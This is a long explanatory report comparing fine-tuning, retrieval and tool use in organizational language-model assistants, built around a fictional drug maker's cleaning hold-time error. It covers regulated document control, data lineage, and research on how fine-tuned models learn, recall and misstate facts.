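# Auditing the knowledge sources of language models adapted by organizations: fine-tuning, retrieval and tool use compared

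## What does it mean to audit the source of an answer?

Auditing the source of an answer means establishing afterwards, from evidence, where its content came from and whether that source was the right one. Many companies, hospitals and public agencies now give their staff assistants that run on a large language model. Another company usually supplies the general-purpose model, known as the base model, which contains little or nothing about the organization's own procedures, prices or customers. The organization has to add that knowledge by training the model further on its own texts (fine-tuning), placing relevant documents in the model's input when a question arrives (retrieval), or letting the model query other software (tool use).

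An invented case shows what such an audit involves. Up to revision 6, a drug maker's written cleaning procedure allowed a mixing vessel to stand uncleaned for at most 72 hours after a batch. Revision 7, effective 1 March, cuts the limit to 48 hours. On 10 March an operator asks the company's assistant how long a vessel may wait, and the assistant answers 72 hours. The operator leaves the vessel uncleaned for 60 hours, 12 hours over the new limit.

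The company and its numbers are fictional, but the kind of rule is real. Under Annex 15 of the European Commission's guidelines on good manufacturing practice, in operation since October 2015, drug makers should consider the time between manufacture and cleaning and define a "dirty hold time". The US rule is looser, and *Equipment cleaning and maintenance*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires manufacturers to clean equipment at appropriate intervals and to have written procedures. The limit matters because a company has to show that its cleaning works. A vessel that stood for 60 hours falls outside the conditions the company now accepts, so somebody must decide what to do about the next batch made in it.

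An auditor investigating the incident first asks whether the 72 came from the cleaning procedure or from another source, such as a training slide, an old email or another factory's procedure. If it came from the procedure, the auditor finds out which revision it was and whether that revision was in force, since the newest revision may not be in force yet. If managers approved revision 7 on 20 February, the newest approved text gave 48 hours for the rest of that month, while the correct answer was still 72. The auditor also needs to know who approved the text, since a draft can have the same wording as a procedure that the quality department has signed. Regulated manufacturers record this information for every controlled document, meaning one with an owner, an approval, a version number and an effective date. Finally, the auditor asks how the company will make sure that the next operator gets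 48, and who is responsible for the 72: the operator, the owner of the procedure, the team that runs the assistant, or the supplier of the base model.

With a paper binder, the auditor could settle most of this by reading a page header, but a language model's answer may have no page to check.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) puts the average at about three quarters of an English word. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After the words "A vessel may stand uncleaned for at most", a model might give "72" a probability of 0.7 and "48" a probability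 of 0.1, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens, so the software would pick "72" most of the time.

These probabilities depend on the weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. A large model has billions of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a training program takes a passage of text, has the model predict each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that the statements in that text have no true-or-false labels. Training also does not distinguish limits in force from withdrawn ones, so an outdated sentence makes its own words more probable just as a current one does.

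Each training passage changes many weights slightly, and each weight ends up reflecting many passages, so nothing in the finished model corresponds to a page reference. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, concludes that the weights do not link back to the training data by default, and that current models cannot trace their output to its original sources. It adds that the large commercial developers keep their training data secret, so an outsider cannot even search it for a likely origin. Asking the assistant for its source does not solve the problem, because the same process that produced the answer produces the reply. Sharpton and colleagues warn that a model asked for a reference may produce text in the form of a citation whether or not the cited work exists. An invented reference reads as fluently as a real one.

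The 72 may also have no source. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved that, in a simplified setting, pretrained models make up facts even when their training text contains no errors. The rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss country capitals, which recur constantly. Birthdays can't be worked out from other facts, and a hold time for one company's vessels is much more like a birthday than a capital. If the procedure is confidential, the base model's training text probably never included it. Later training reduces this guessing but doesn't end it, so the model may well produce a number anyway, and 72 hours, or three days,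 is a plausible round figure. The auditor therefore has to consider that the answer may match revision 6 by coincidence.

### What happens to revision 7

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on the company's own material. Staff gather examples, either the documents themselves or question-and-answer pairs, such as "How long may a mixing vessel stand uncleaned?" with the answer "72 hours". The training program adjusts the weights on these examples, as in pretraining but on a far smaller scale, until "72" becomes a likely continuation of questions like that one. The company saves the result as a new version of the model, which can then answer such questions without a document in its input.

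If the company fine-tuned the assistant on revision 6 in January, the assistant does not change on 1 March, even if staff publish revision 7 and destroy every copy of revision 6, because its weights stay the same. To bring in the new limit, someone has to write new examples, retrain the model, test it and put it into service in place of the old one, which is a lot of work to change one number. *An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* (2025) advises small and medium-sized manufacturers against fine-tuning because it takes specialist knowledge and computing power that such firms often lack.

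Retrieval does not change the model's weights. Software cuts the company's documents into passages and stores them in a searchable index. Many systems also store an embedding for each passage, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When the operator asks a question, the software pastes the few passages that match it best into the model's input and instructs the model to answer from them, often with citations. The model still writes token by token, but a passage containing "48 hours" makes "48" a much more probable continuation. Hohensinner and colleagues note that one can attribute such an answer to its documents because the system supplied them.

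Revision 7 reaches this assistant when someone adds it to the index, which may not happen on 1 March. If revision 6 stays in the index, the search can return either or both, because the two passages differ by a single number and the search ranks them by closeness to the question, not by effective date. Even when the right passage is in the input, the answer may not come from it. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) found that between 1.2% and 15.7% of citable claims, depending on the model, came from the model's weights although the system had supplied relevant passages.

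An operator can also paste the whole cleaning procedure into the prompt (the text the model receives) and ask about it. This amounts to retrieval without a search, so no search can pick the wrong passage. Otherwise little changes. The fact is in the input, the model's weights do not change, and the answer can be only as current as the pasted copy. A model can process only so much text at once (its context window), and Sharpton and colleagues caution that models attend unevenly across long inputs, so a passage that fits in the window may still have no effect on the answer.

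In tool use, developers give the model a description of programs it can call, such as a lookup that takes a vessel's identification number and returns the current hold time from the manufacturing database. When the operator asks about a vessel, the model writes a request in a fixed format instead of an answer. The surrounding software runs the request and adds the result, say "48 h", to the model's input, and the model uses it to write the answer. Revision 7 takes effect here when someone changes the database record. If the people who revised the procedure forgot to update the record, the lookup returns 72 even though every component worked as designed. If they did update it, the operator should get 48, unless the model skips the lookup or sends the wrong vessel number. Sharpton and colleagues argue that such tools move the work of checking but do not remove it.

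In an audit, it helps to separate document retrieval from other tool calls, although Sharpton and colleagues class retrieval as one more tool, which is reasonable in software terms. After retrieval, the auditor looks for a passage in a particular version of a document, whereas after a database call the auditor needs the value that a record held at a particular minute, which someone may have overwritten since.

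Real systems often combine the methods. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical but realistic mortgage assistant that a bank has fine-tuned on its mortgage policies and customer service transcripts, and connected to its product catalogs so that it can look up current rates. When a customer complains about unsuitable advice, the bank needs to know which fine-tuned version was running that day and how engineers had configured everything around it. *VIVID* (2026) describes an enterprise assistant whose developers fine-tuned a small search model on pairs of user requests and matching tools. The search model retrieves candidate tools and the main model calls them, so all three methods contribute to one reply. In an earlier version, the search step was the main cause of failed tasks. If the drug maker's assistant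 were designed like the bank's, the 72 could have come from the fine-tuned weights or from a stale database record, and the operator would have seen the same sentence either way.

### Traceability, correctability and accountability

Traceability is the ability to show which source, and which version of it, an answer came from. Ojewale and colleagues use the word more broadly, to mean the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behavior at a given time, and to link the outcome to the people responsible. An auditor of the 72-hour answer first needs traceability in the narrow sense, and then in the broader sense to find out why revision 6 was still in use.

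Citations are the most visible form of traceability, but they are not the only evidence of an answer's source. A log of database calls is evidence whether or not the answer includes a citation, and a record of the training examples is weaker evidence. *Auditable by Construction* (2026), a paper on analyzing company finances with language models, reports that a model without any documents produced no citations. Its conclusion that "a system that cannot cite cannot be audited even in principle" therefore seems too strong.

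Correctability is the ability to change or remove a fact and to show that later answers follow the change. People often forget the second part. Annex 15 asks drug makers to confirm, where appropriate, that a change to a process has worked, and the same check suits an assistant. Getting 48 hours in reply to the original question is a start. But if an operator asks whether a vessel that finished its batch at eight on Monday morning can wait until eight on Thursday, that answer must also change from yes to no.

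Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain a false output, correct it and bear the consequences. Ojewale and colleagues divide accountability into identifiable actors, some means of questioning them, and the possibility of consequences, all of which depend on records. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization whose AI principles many governments have adopted, distinguishes accountability from responsibility and liability in its *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*. Responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome, and liability generally concerns adverse legal consequences. So the employee who forgot to update the index may be responsible for the 72, and a court may find the company liable, but the accountable party has to explain what happened and see that it does not recur.

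An assistant can have one of these properties and lack another. Say the drug maker uses retrieval, and the assistant correctly cites revision 6 of the cleaning procedure. Over the years, staff have copied the 72-hour limit into training slides, shift handover templates and a scanned summary sheet. When they delete revision 6 from the index, the assistant cites the slides instead. Every answer is traceable, but the fact is still hard to correct because staff have to find every copy.

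An error can also be easy to correct while nobody is accountable for it. Suppose an engineer hears about the incident and adds a line giving the limit as 48 hours to the instructions that the software places before every question. Within minutes the answers are right, however anyone phrases the question. The engineer tells nobody. No one is responsible for the new line or checks which vessels stood too long between 1 and 10 March. When revision 8 changes the limit again, the forgotten line will conflict with it.

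An answer does not become traceable because someone takes responsibility for it. A quality director might sign a statement accepting full accountability for a fine-tuned assistant. If an inspector asks why the assistant answered 72, the director can produce the training examples, the date of the training run, and the example that came from revision 6. Without further evidence, though, the director can offer only a plausible guess about whether that example caused the answer.

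## How do regulated industries control authoritative information?

If the operator had read "72 hours" on a printed page, the quality director could have shown the inspector that page and the signatures on file. Industries in which a wrong instruction can hurt people have long worked this way. The US nuclear quality assurance rule dates from 1970, and the core of the US drug rules from 1978. A controlled document goes through much the same stages in all of these industries. Revision 7 of the cleaning procedure will serve as the example.

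### From draft to effective date

Suppose laboratory tests show that residue left in a mixing vessel for 72 hours no longer washes off reliably. The department that runs the vessels drafts a new cleaning procedure that limits the wait before washing to 48 hours. Part 211 of the US drug rules, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), governs what the procedure must contain and who must approve it. Section 211.67 requires the procedure to assign responsibility for the work, set a schedule, describe the methods and materials in sufficient detail, and provide for an inspection immediately before the equipment is used again.

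Section 211.100 requires the appropriate departments to draft, review and approve each production procedure, and the company's quality control unit must then review and approve it. The same rule applies to changes, so reducing 72 to 48 in an existing procedure requires the same approvals as writing a new one. Section 211.22 gives the quality control unit authority to approve or reject materials, finished products and every procedure that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity.

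The company needs a separate unit because the production department has an interest in the outcome. A 48-hour limit may mean calling in cleaners on a Sunday, and a manager who is behind schedule might accept 72 hours. Appendix B to Part 50 of the US nuclear regulations (reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*) requires that people with quality duties have sufficient independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. Its Criterion VI, on document control, requires authorized personnel to review documents for adequacy and approve their release. The organizations that did the original review also review any changes, unless the plant's operator designates another. Reviewers who accepted a 72-hour limit, for example, should know which tests supported it.

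Medical device makers follow a similar rule. Since 2 February 2026, the US device regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in that industry. Clause 4.2.4 of the standard requires companies to approve documents before issuing them. Either the function that approved the original or another designated function with access to the background information must approve any changes.

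Managers sign revision 7 on 20 February and set 1 March as its effective date. The 2011 version of the European guide's chapter on documentation calls for such a date, as does a July 2025 draft, PIC/S's *Chapter 4*. (PIC/S, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, is an association of medicines inspectorates.) Under the draft, each signature should also have a clear meaning, such as authorship, review or approval. Otherwise an auditor who finds three names on the last page can't tell who accepted the new limit and who only typed it.

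The company uses the nine days before 1 March for training and distribution. Section 211.25 requires staff to receive training in the written procedures that relate to their work, repeated often enough to keep them familiar with those procedures. Criterion VI requires documents to be distributed to the place where people do the work, and used there.

Aviation also puts a duty on the reader. Under US airline rules, the company must give maintenance staff its manual and all changes to it, and must mark every changed page with the date of its last revision. Each person who holds a copy must keep it up to date and within reach while working. Repair stations must have current maintenance data accessible during the relevant work. For ordinary maintenance, mechanics follow the manufacturer's current manual or other methods acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration, but for a major repair,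 the agency must have approved the technical data. A drug maker, by contrast, approves its own cleaning procedure, and inspectors look at it afterwards.

### Revision, withdrawal and archiving

On 1 March the operator should be able to find revision 7 and should not come across revision 6. The draft Chapter 4 expects companies to control the issuing, revision, replacement and withdrawal of all documents and to keep revision histories. ISO 13485 requires companies to prevent the unintended use of obsolete documents. For paper documents, a common method is to print numbered copies, list who holds each one, and collect all the old copies when a new revision takes effect.

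Part 211 is strictest about labels. Companies must destroy outdated labels and, in most cases, also reconcile the number issued with the numbers used and returned. An outdated label can leave the factory on a bottle, and the company then no longer controls who reads it.

Manufacturers still need a copy of a procedure after withdrawing it. Batches made in February followed revision 6, and an inspector who asks about one of them years later will need to see that revision. Part 211 requires manufacturers to keep batch records for at least one year after the batch expires. The draft Chapter 4 requires them to be kept for one year after expiry or five years after certification by a Qualified Person, the expert who certifies batches for release in Europe, whichever is longer. If a batch is certified in April 2026 and expires in April 2028, the US period ends in April 2029 and the European one in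 April 2031. For most other documents, the draft ties retention to the activity they support, which is a good reason to keep revision 6 as long as the records of the batches made under it. ISO 13485 also requires device makers to keep at least one copy of an obsolete document for a defined period.

A company therefore has to take revision 6 out of use and still be able to show it to an inspector. If staff delete the old file, they have nothing to show, and if they leave it in the shared folder "for reference", an operator may follow it by mistake.

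The controls continue after publication. Section 211.182 requires a log for major equipment, with the date, time, product and lot number of each batch, and signatures or initials from the people who did and double-checked the cleaning. In the invented case, this log shows that the vessel stood for 60 hours. Under section 211.100, the company must record and justify any deviation from a written procedure, including the operator's unknowing deviation from revision 7.

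### ALCOA+

The draft Chapter 4 divides documentation into instructions, which tell people what to do, and records, which show what they did. The steps so far mostly concern instructions. For records, inspectors use the ALCOA principles: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. ALCOA+ adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. The draft adds a tenth, traceable, and calls the result ALCOA++. The examples below all come from the cleaning of one vessel.

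| Principle | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies the person or system that acted, and when | The log names the operator who cleaned the vessel; "night shift" is too vague |
| Legible | A later reader can read and understand the entry | The limit reads "48 h", and no handwritten 4 could pass for a 9 |
| Contemporaneous | Staff record an event as it happens | The operator enters the end of the batch at 20:05, and does not fill it in from memory the next morning |
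| Original | The first capture of the information survives, in a usable form | The company keeps the searchable sensor file as well as a printout of it |
| Accurate | The entry is true | A technician has checked the clock that timed the 60 hours |
| Complete | Nothing needed to reconstruct the event is missing | A failed rinse test stays in the record next to the later one that passed |
| Consistent | Formats and sequence follow a fixed convention | All sites write the day before the month, so 03/04 always means 3 April |
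| Enduring | The record lasts for the whole retention period | The company copies printouts on heat-sensitive paper before they fade |
| Available | Reviewers can get the record when they need it | An inspector can open the February log although the company has replaced the old software |
| Traceable | Recorded identifiers allow someone to follow the data's history, changes and location | After a correction from 58 to 60 hours, the log's identifiers still lead back to the 58 |

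A record can meet all ten principles and still describe a mistake. The log accurately shows that a vessel stood for 60 hours, and a perfect copy of revision 6 accurately shows a limit that is no longer in force. ALCOA+ gives an investigator reliable evidence about the past, while document control has to ensure that people work from the right text. An assistant needs both kinds of control, because its reply serves as an instruction to the operator who reads it and becomes a record once someone asks what the assistant wrote.

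### Data lineage in banking

Document control works well for official copies but much less well for numbers that people retype elsewhere. Banks have had to deal with the second problem because the figures in their risk reports pass through many systems. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, many large banks could not quickly add up how much they stood to lose if a particular borrower or trading partner failed. In January 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the main international standard setter for bank regulation, responded with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, usually called BCBS 239. Under BCBS 239, banks should, among other things, work towards a single authoritative source for each type of risk data.

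Supervisors and banks now usually discuss this task in terms of data lineage, the documented path of a figure from the system that first recorded it, through every transfer and calculation, to the report where it appears. For example, a bank might report an exposure of €240 million to one energy company. The lineage might show €150 million from the loan system, €60 million from derivatives, converted from dollars by a program at that day's rate, and €30 million in guarantees that an employee typed into a spreadsheet. If the guarantee figure is wrong, staff can trace it back to the spreadsheet and forward to every other report that used the same cell. In its 2024 guide on the subject, the European Central Bank says it expects lineage at the level of individual data attributes.

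The drug maker cannot trace the hold time forward from the cleaning procedure to its copies. If staff had recorded each copy as they made it, the procedure's owner could have listed every affected slide and template on 20 February and had them changed by 1 March. The draft Chapter 4 asks for something similar, that companies be able to reconstruct all the processing behind derived data, but it is aimed more at calculated results than at a number on a slide.

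Tracking data lineage is expensive, and banks have struggled with it. In 2023, ten years after publishing its principles on risk data, the Basel Committee found that only two of the 31 global banks it had assessed fully complied with all of them. A drug maker has far fewer critical numbers to track than a global bank, but also less experience doing so.

### Rules under revision

European drafts of a revised Chapter 4, a revised Annex 11 on computerized systems, and a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence, whose testing requirements concern validation, appeared on 7 July 2025. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and PIC/S wrote them together. According to *Drafts of EU GMP Guideline Annex 11, Annex 22 and Chapter 4* (2025), Chapter 4 would grow from 9 to 17 pages and Annex 11 from 5 to 19. Validation takes up the most space in the current Annex 11, while the longest parts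 of the draft cover security and who may access a system.

The draft Chapter 4 would change little about the life cycle of a controlled document, but it would also require companies to run a data governance system. This system would consist of documented arrangements for keeping data reliable from creation to disposal, with controls in proportion to the risk. It would have to define who owns the data throughout that time. Paper, electronic files, photographs and video would all have to meet the same requirements. If a service provider hosts the records, the drug maker would have to understand and justify the provider's controls.

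Under paragraph 4.24, the regulated company is accountable for the integrity of documents, records or data that it produces or processes with artificial intelligence. If the drug maker's assistant filled in a cleaning record wrongly, inspectors would hold the company accountable, not the supplier of the base model.

Industry has objected to parts of the draft. In its *Submission of comments on Chapter 4*, ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, warned that repeating requirements from other parts of the guide would lead to inconsistencies over time, the same problem as with the 72 hours on the training slides. *EMA* (2025), a commentary for quality professionals, estimated that the inspectors had completely rewritten about half of the chapter. It predicted that controlling numbered blank forms would raise laboratories' costs without measurably improving quality. It also pointed out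 that the draft defines true, certified and verified copies but no longer lists the controlled copy.

Neither draft is in force, so companies still work under the 2011 versions. According to GMP Publishing's *EMA*, the EMA inspectors' work plan set the last quarter of 2026 as the target for both. An EMA speaker said at a conference in April that the review of comments on Chapter 4 was complete, but that the group working on Annex 11 had sorted about 2,900 comments and still had to examine them in detail (Paris, 2026, *European GMP Regulations*). The PIC/S news page that carries *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025) has entries up to 12 November 2026, but none announces the adoption of either text. The September revision of the shared guide changed only an annex on retained samples.

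US nuclear regulators are moving towards less detailed requirements. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a streamlined set of quality criteria that plants could use instead of Appendix B. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* describes the proposal as performance-based, with requirements graded for different equipment. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

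### Six tests for a store of knowledge

These rules suggest six tests for any store where an organization keeps facts that people act on, whether a binder, a database, a search index or a model. A store passes a test if someone can show evidence for a particular fact on a particular past date. For the drug maker, the fact is the hold time and the date is 10 March.

1. Owner: which person or department had to keep this fact correct?
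2. Approval: who, with the authority to do so, accepted it for use, and was at least one of them independent of the people who wanted it?
3. Version: which revision did the store hold, and can an auditor tell it apart from the one before?
4. Effective date: from what date did the fact apply, and did the store keep it out of use until then?
5. Withdrawal: did the previous version, including its copies, go out of use while one copy stayed in the archive?
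6. Record of change: who changed what, when and why, in a form that nobody can quietly alter?

Lineage has no test of its own because it is part of withdrawal: nobody can withdraw copies without knowing where they are.

An ordinary company wiki passes some of these tests. The software numbers every edit and records who made it and when, which covers the version and most of the record of change, although many editors leave the reason blank. The wiki usually fails on approval, because anyone with an account can edit the page, and on the effective date, because a change goes live as soon as it is saved. An employee who types "48 hours" into the wiki on 20 February makes it wrong for the rest of the month. The training slide fails nearly every test, and even if it names an author, that person has probably moved to another department.

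The six tests establish which statement the organization had adopted as its own, which an auditor needs to know to judge the assistant's answer. A statement can pass them and still be false. If the laboratory made an error and residue becomes hard to remove after 40 hours, revision 7 passes all six tests but is unsafe.

### What the analogy misses

All these rules depend on a trained person reading the document. An operator who opens revision 7 knows to check the header and reads the exception, two lines further down, for vessels that held a sticky product. The operator may also remember that the limit used to be longer and ask a supervisor about it. A language model may receive a passage from revision 7 without the header, because the software that splits the document into passages can separate the two. An operator who reads only the model's reply sees neither the header nor the exception.

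The assistant also writes new text every time. Under the draft Chapter 4, companies should make working copies from master documents in a way that introduces no errors or alterations. A photocopier does this well enough, but the assistant's text may leave out the exception, and nobody in the quality unit has approved it. The company could limit the assistant to pointing operators to the right page, so that a trained person still reads the approved text, but this would lose much of the convenience. If operators act on the reply itself, they are relying on text that the approval of revision 7 doesn't cover.

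An operator who has worked with a 72-hour limit for ten years may never look it up again, even after it changes to 48 hours, and withdrawing the old document does not erase the number from memory. Regulated companies therefore retrain operators, have a second person check their work, and review logs for vessels that stood too long. A supervisor can reasonably expect an operator who has learned the 48-hour limit to apply it however a question is phrased, but the company has to test whether a model does.

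## Which method gives the most accurate answers?

When the answer is in a company document, models have usually answered more accurately with the relevant passage in their input than after training on the document. Fine-tuning can be as accurate, but in the experiments where it was, researchers had to generate far more training text than the documents contained. One recent result appears to show that fine-tuning is much more accurate than retrieval, so it needs a close look.

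### Comparisons on the same questions

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, tested three models with about 7 billion weights each on events from 2024, after the models' training data ended. They cut Wikipedia descriptions of the events into short chunks and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each write two multiple-choice questions per chunk. Each question was meant to require combining several facts. The test had more than 10,000 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 0.25.

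Each model first answered unaided. For retrieval, a search program found 20 candidate passages, a second program re-ranked them, and the top four were added to the model's input. The researchers also trained one copy of each model on the raw event descriptions and another on question-answer pairs. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-Instruct |
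|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided base model | 0.276 | 0.278 | 0.326 |
| Trained on raw text | 0.320 | 0.329 | 0.392 |
| With retrieval | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.753 |
| Trained on question-answer pairs | 0.813 | 0.832 | 0.884 |

Training on raw text barely helped, so a company may gain little from training a model directly on its procedures. Training on question-answer pairs beat retrieval by 13 to 16 points, but a company's own assistant would probably not show the same advantage.

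DeepSeek wrote the training questions and GPT-4 the test questions, both from the same text. This overlap is not a flaw in itself, because a company would also train on the facts it expects questions about. But questions written by language models may contain giveaways, such as a correct option that is longer than the others, and a model can learn to spot these without learning anything about the event. Training on some events and testing on others would show how much of the score came from giveaways, but the study did not do this. Yang and colleagues warn that this kind of training can mix learning facts with learning the test.

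The scoring also favored fine-tuning. The models trained on question-answer pairs had an added classification head, which outputs one score per option instead of text. Such a model can pick "48 hours" from a list of four, but the operator in the cleaning example asks an open question. The retrieval models had no training on the test format and had only three worked examples in the prompt. A fairer comparison would have given them the same training.

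Multiple-choice tests can also overstate a fine-tuned model's accuracy, because the model may recognize answers it cannot produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts. The models consistently learned to recognize a right answer before they could produce it. For part of the training, they recognized answers well above chance but produced almost none.

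The other rows of the table agree with older work. For *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about US events from late 2023. Mistral-7B scored 0.481 unaided, 0.504 after training on the raw articles and 0.875 with retrieval. Adding ten paraphrases of each passage to the training data raised the fine-tuned score to 0.588. With retrieval, that fine-tuned model scored 0.830, lower than the original model with retrieval. They did not train on question-answer pairs, so their results can't be used to check Yang's highest figures.

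Both studies used small models and Wikipedia. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to the size of GPT-4o on car manuals and confidential quality tickets from BMW. The questions were open-ended, and GPT-4o graded the answers. Retrieval consistently did better than fine-tuning, even though the researchers fine-tuned each model on more than 10,000 question-answer pairs per collection. With retrieval, the open 70-billion-weight model Llama 3.3 matched GPT-4o on the manuals.

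The BMW team also estimated what a wrong answer costs. They assumed that an employee spends 10 cents' worth of time checking each answer, and a dollar's worth finding the answer by hand when the assistant fails. On the quality tickets, a model without retrieval cost up to $1.43 per question and fine-tuning cost about as much, so employees would have done better without the assistant.

GPT-4o also wrote each BMW question from a single ticket or manual section, and retrieval searched those same tickets and sections. Each search therefore had a clear target, unlike one where revisions 6 and 7 of a cleaning procedure both match. The models are also well behind the best now available. Newer ones may make better use of both retrieved passages and training examples, but their pretraining won't include BMW's internal tickets either.

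There is less evidence on tool use. *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) compared ordinary retrieval with a model that ran its own keyword searches through the documents. The searching model generally scored slightly lower, but it scored about 6 points higher on FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial filings. None of these studies tested fine-tuning, retrieval and tool use on the same questions. They also provide little evidence about looking up a single value, such as a hold time in a database.

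### How much training text it takes

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, tried to make fine-tuning more accurate by having a model write its own study material. The model proposed ways to study each document, such as a timeline, an analogy or a set of questions, and then carried them out. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the results and tested it on obscure facts from Wikipedia. The base model answered 7% of the questions correctly. Training on repeated copies of the articles raised this to 16%, on paraphrases to 26%, on question-answer pairs to 48% and on the study material to 66%. The last score equaled the base model's when it was given the right documents in its input.

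Fine-tuning did less well on FinanceBench, where many questions require reasoning as well as recall. The best fine-tuned model reached 27%, against 44% for the base model when given the documents. Recall of the Wikipedia facts also fell substantially when the researchers added 4 or 16 times as many articles to the training material. They restored it with a much higher learning rate (larger weight changes at each step), more general text in the mix and up to ten times as many training steps.

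*SPA* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) came closest to matching retrieval under ideal conditions. It used seven fixed prompts to rewrite 200 Wikipedia passages in forms such as case studies, discussions and teachers' explanations, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the rewritten text. The model correctly answered 31.3% of the questions about the passages before training and 91.3% afterwards, compared with 91.4% when it had the passages in its input. But this took 3,200 rewritten versions of each passage, a total of 120 million tokens, or about 4,000 times the length of the original passages. With 27 versions per passage, the score was 70.7%.

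At the same ratio, a 5,000-token cleaning procedure would need 20 million tokens of rewritten text. The quality unit could not read and approve that much, even though any rewritten passage could introduce an error into the weights.

### Why a learned fact may not come out

A fine-tuned model may give the right answer to one phrasing of a question and fail on another. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, isolated this effect with invented countries and capitals. After training on sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y", a small model completed such sentences correctly 99.5% of the time. It never gave the right answer when the request took the form of a list entry, "- Capital of X:", even with four times as much training.

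A second model was first trained on the capitals of other countries, with each fact in five forms. It then had the same training on the new capitals and answered the list entry correctly 97.7% of the time, although neither training stage included that form. The first stage also helped considerably when its capitals were wrong, so the model had learned something about answering requests that was separate from the facts. The wording just before the answer mattered most. In a version of the experiment with several kinds of fact, ending the list request in "is" instead of a colon raised the score from 0.2% to 81.4%.

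Most of Jang's detailed tests used a model with only 410 million weights. Commercial assistants have been trained on a great variety of requests, so they may well fail less often. But even if an assistant correctly completes "A mixing vessel may stand uncleaned for at most", the drug maker cannot assume it will also correctly fill in a handover form that reads "Max. hold time, mixing vessel:".

A model trained on "A is B" also often cannot go from B to A, a problem that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named in *The Reversal Curse*. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes the experiment, which used invented celebrities. After learning that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, the model was no more likely to give her name than a random one when asked who directed the film. In the drug maker's case, an assistant trained on "Vessel 12 has a 48-hour limit" might fail when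 a shift planner asks which vessels have a 48-hour limit.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues repeated the celebrity test with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model answered almost no reversed questions correctly after fine-tuning on the training sentences, but almost all of them when the same sentences were in its input. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come at the end of a training sentence. Adding model-written rephrasings and reversals of the sentences to the training data largely closed the gap. The failure was also milder when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge, as many company facts do.

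A model may recall a fact reliably yet make little use of it when learning something new. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, so Paris became "crab" because it is in Europe. They fine-tuned models on some places without stating the rule, then asked about others, such as Munich. Across 11 models and 70 kinds of fact, success on the new cases depended less on whether a model could recall the relevant fact, such as Munich's continent, than on whether a simple classifier could read that fact from the model's internal representation of the subject. Within each model, the correlation between this readability and success was 0.87 to 0.92, and it was still at least 0.70 after controlling for recall and three other factors.

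The test covered facts from pretraining, not a company's own, but it suggests that if the drug maker trains its assistant on the new limit for some vessels in building 3, the assistant might not apply the limit to the rest, even if it can list every vessel in the building. Later training can also undo earlier training. When Davidson and colleagues continued training their models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the earlier ones collapsed.

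### Does training on new facts cause false answers?

A fine-tuned model can also start giving wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted training questions by whether Google's PaLM 2 model could already answer them, then varied the share it could not. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than it picked up examples it already knew. As it did learn them, its accuracy on separate test questions fell roughly in a straight line:

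accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (new examples learned ÷ all examples)

With half the examples known and half new, the formula predicts 40.6% accuracy if the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% once it has learned everything. Training only on new facts did more harm. Once the model had learned them all, it correctly answered 56% of the test questions it had previously got right every time, compared with 96% when training stopped early. But early stopping doesn't help a company that wants the model to learn new facts, because the model has learned few of them by then.

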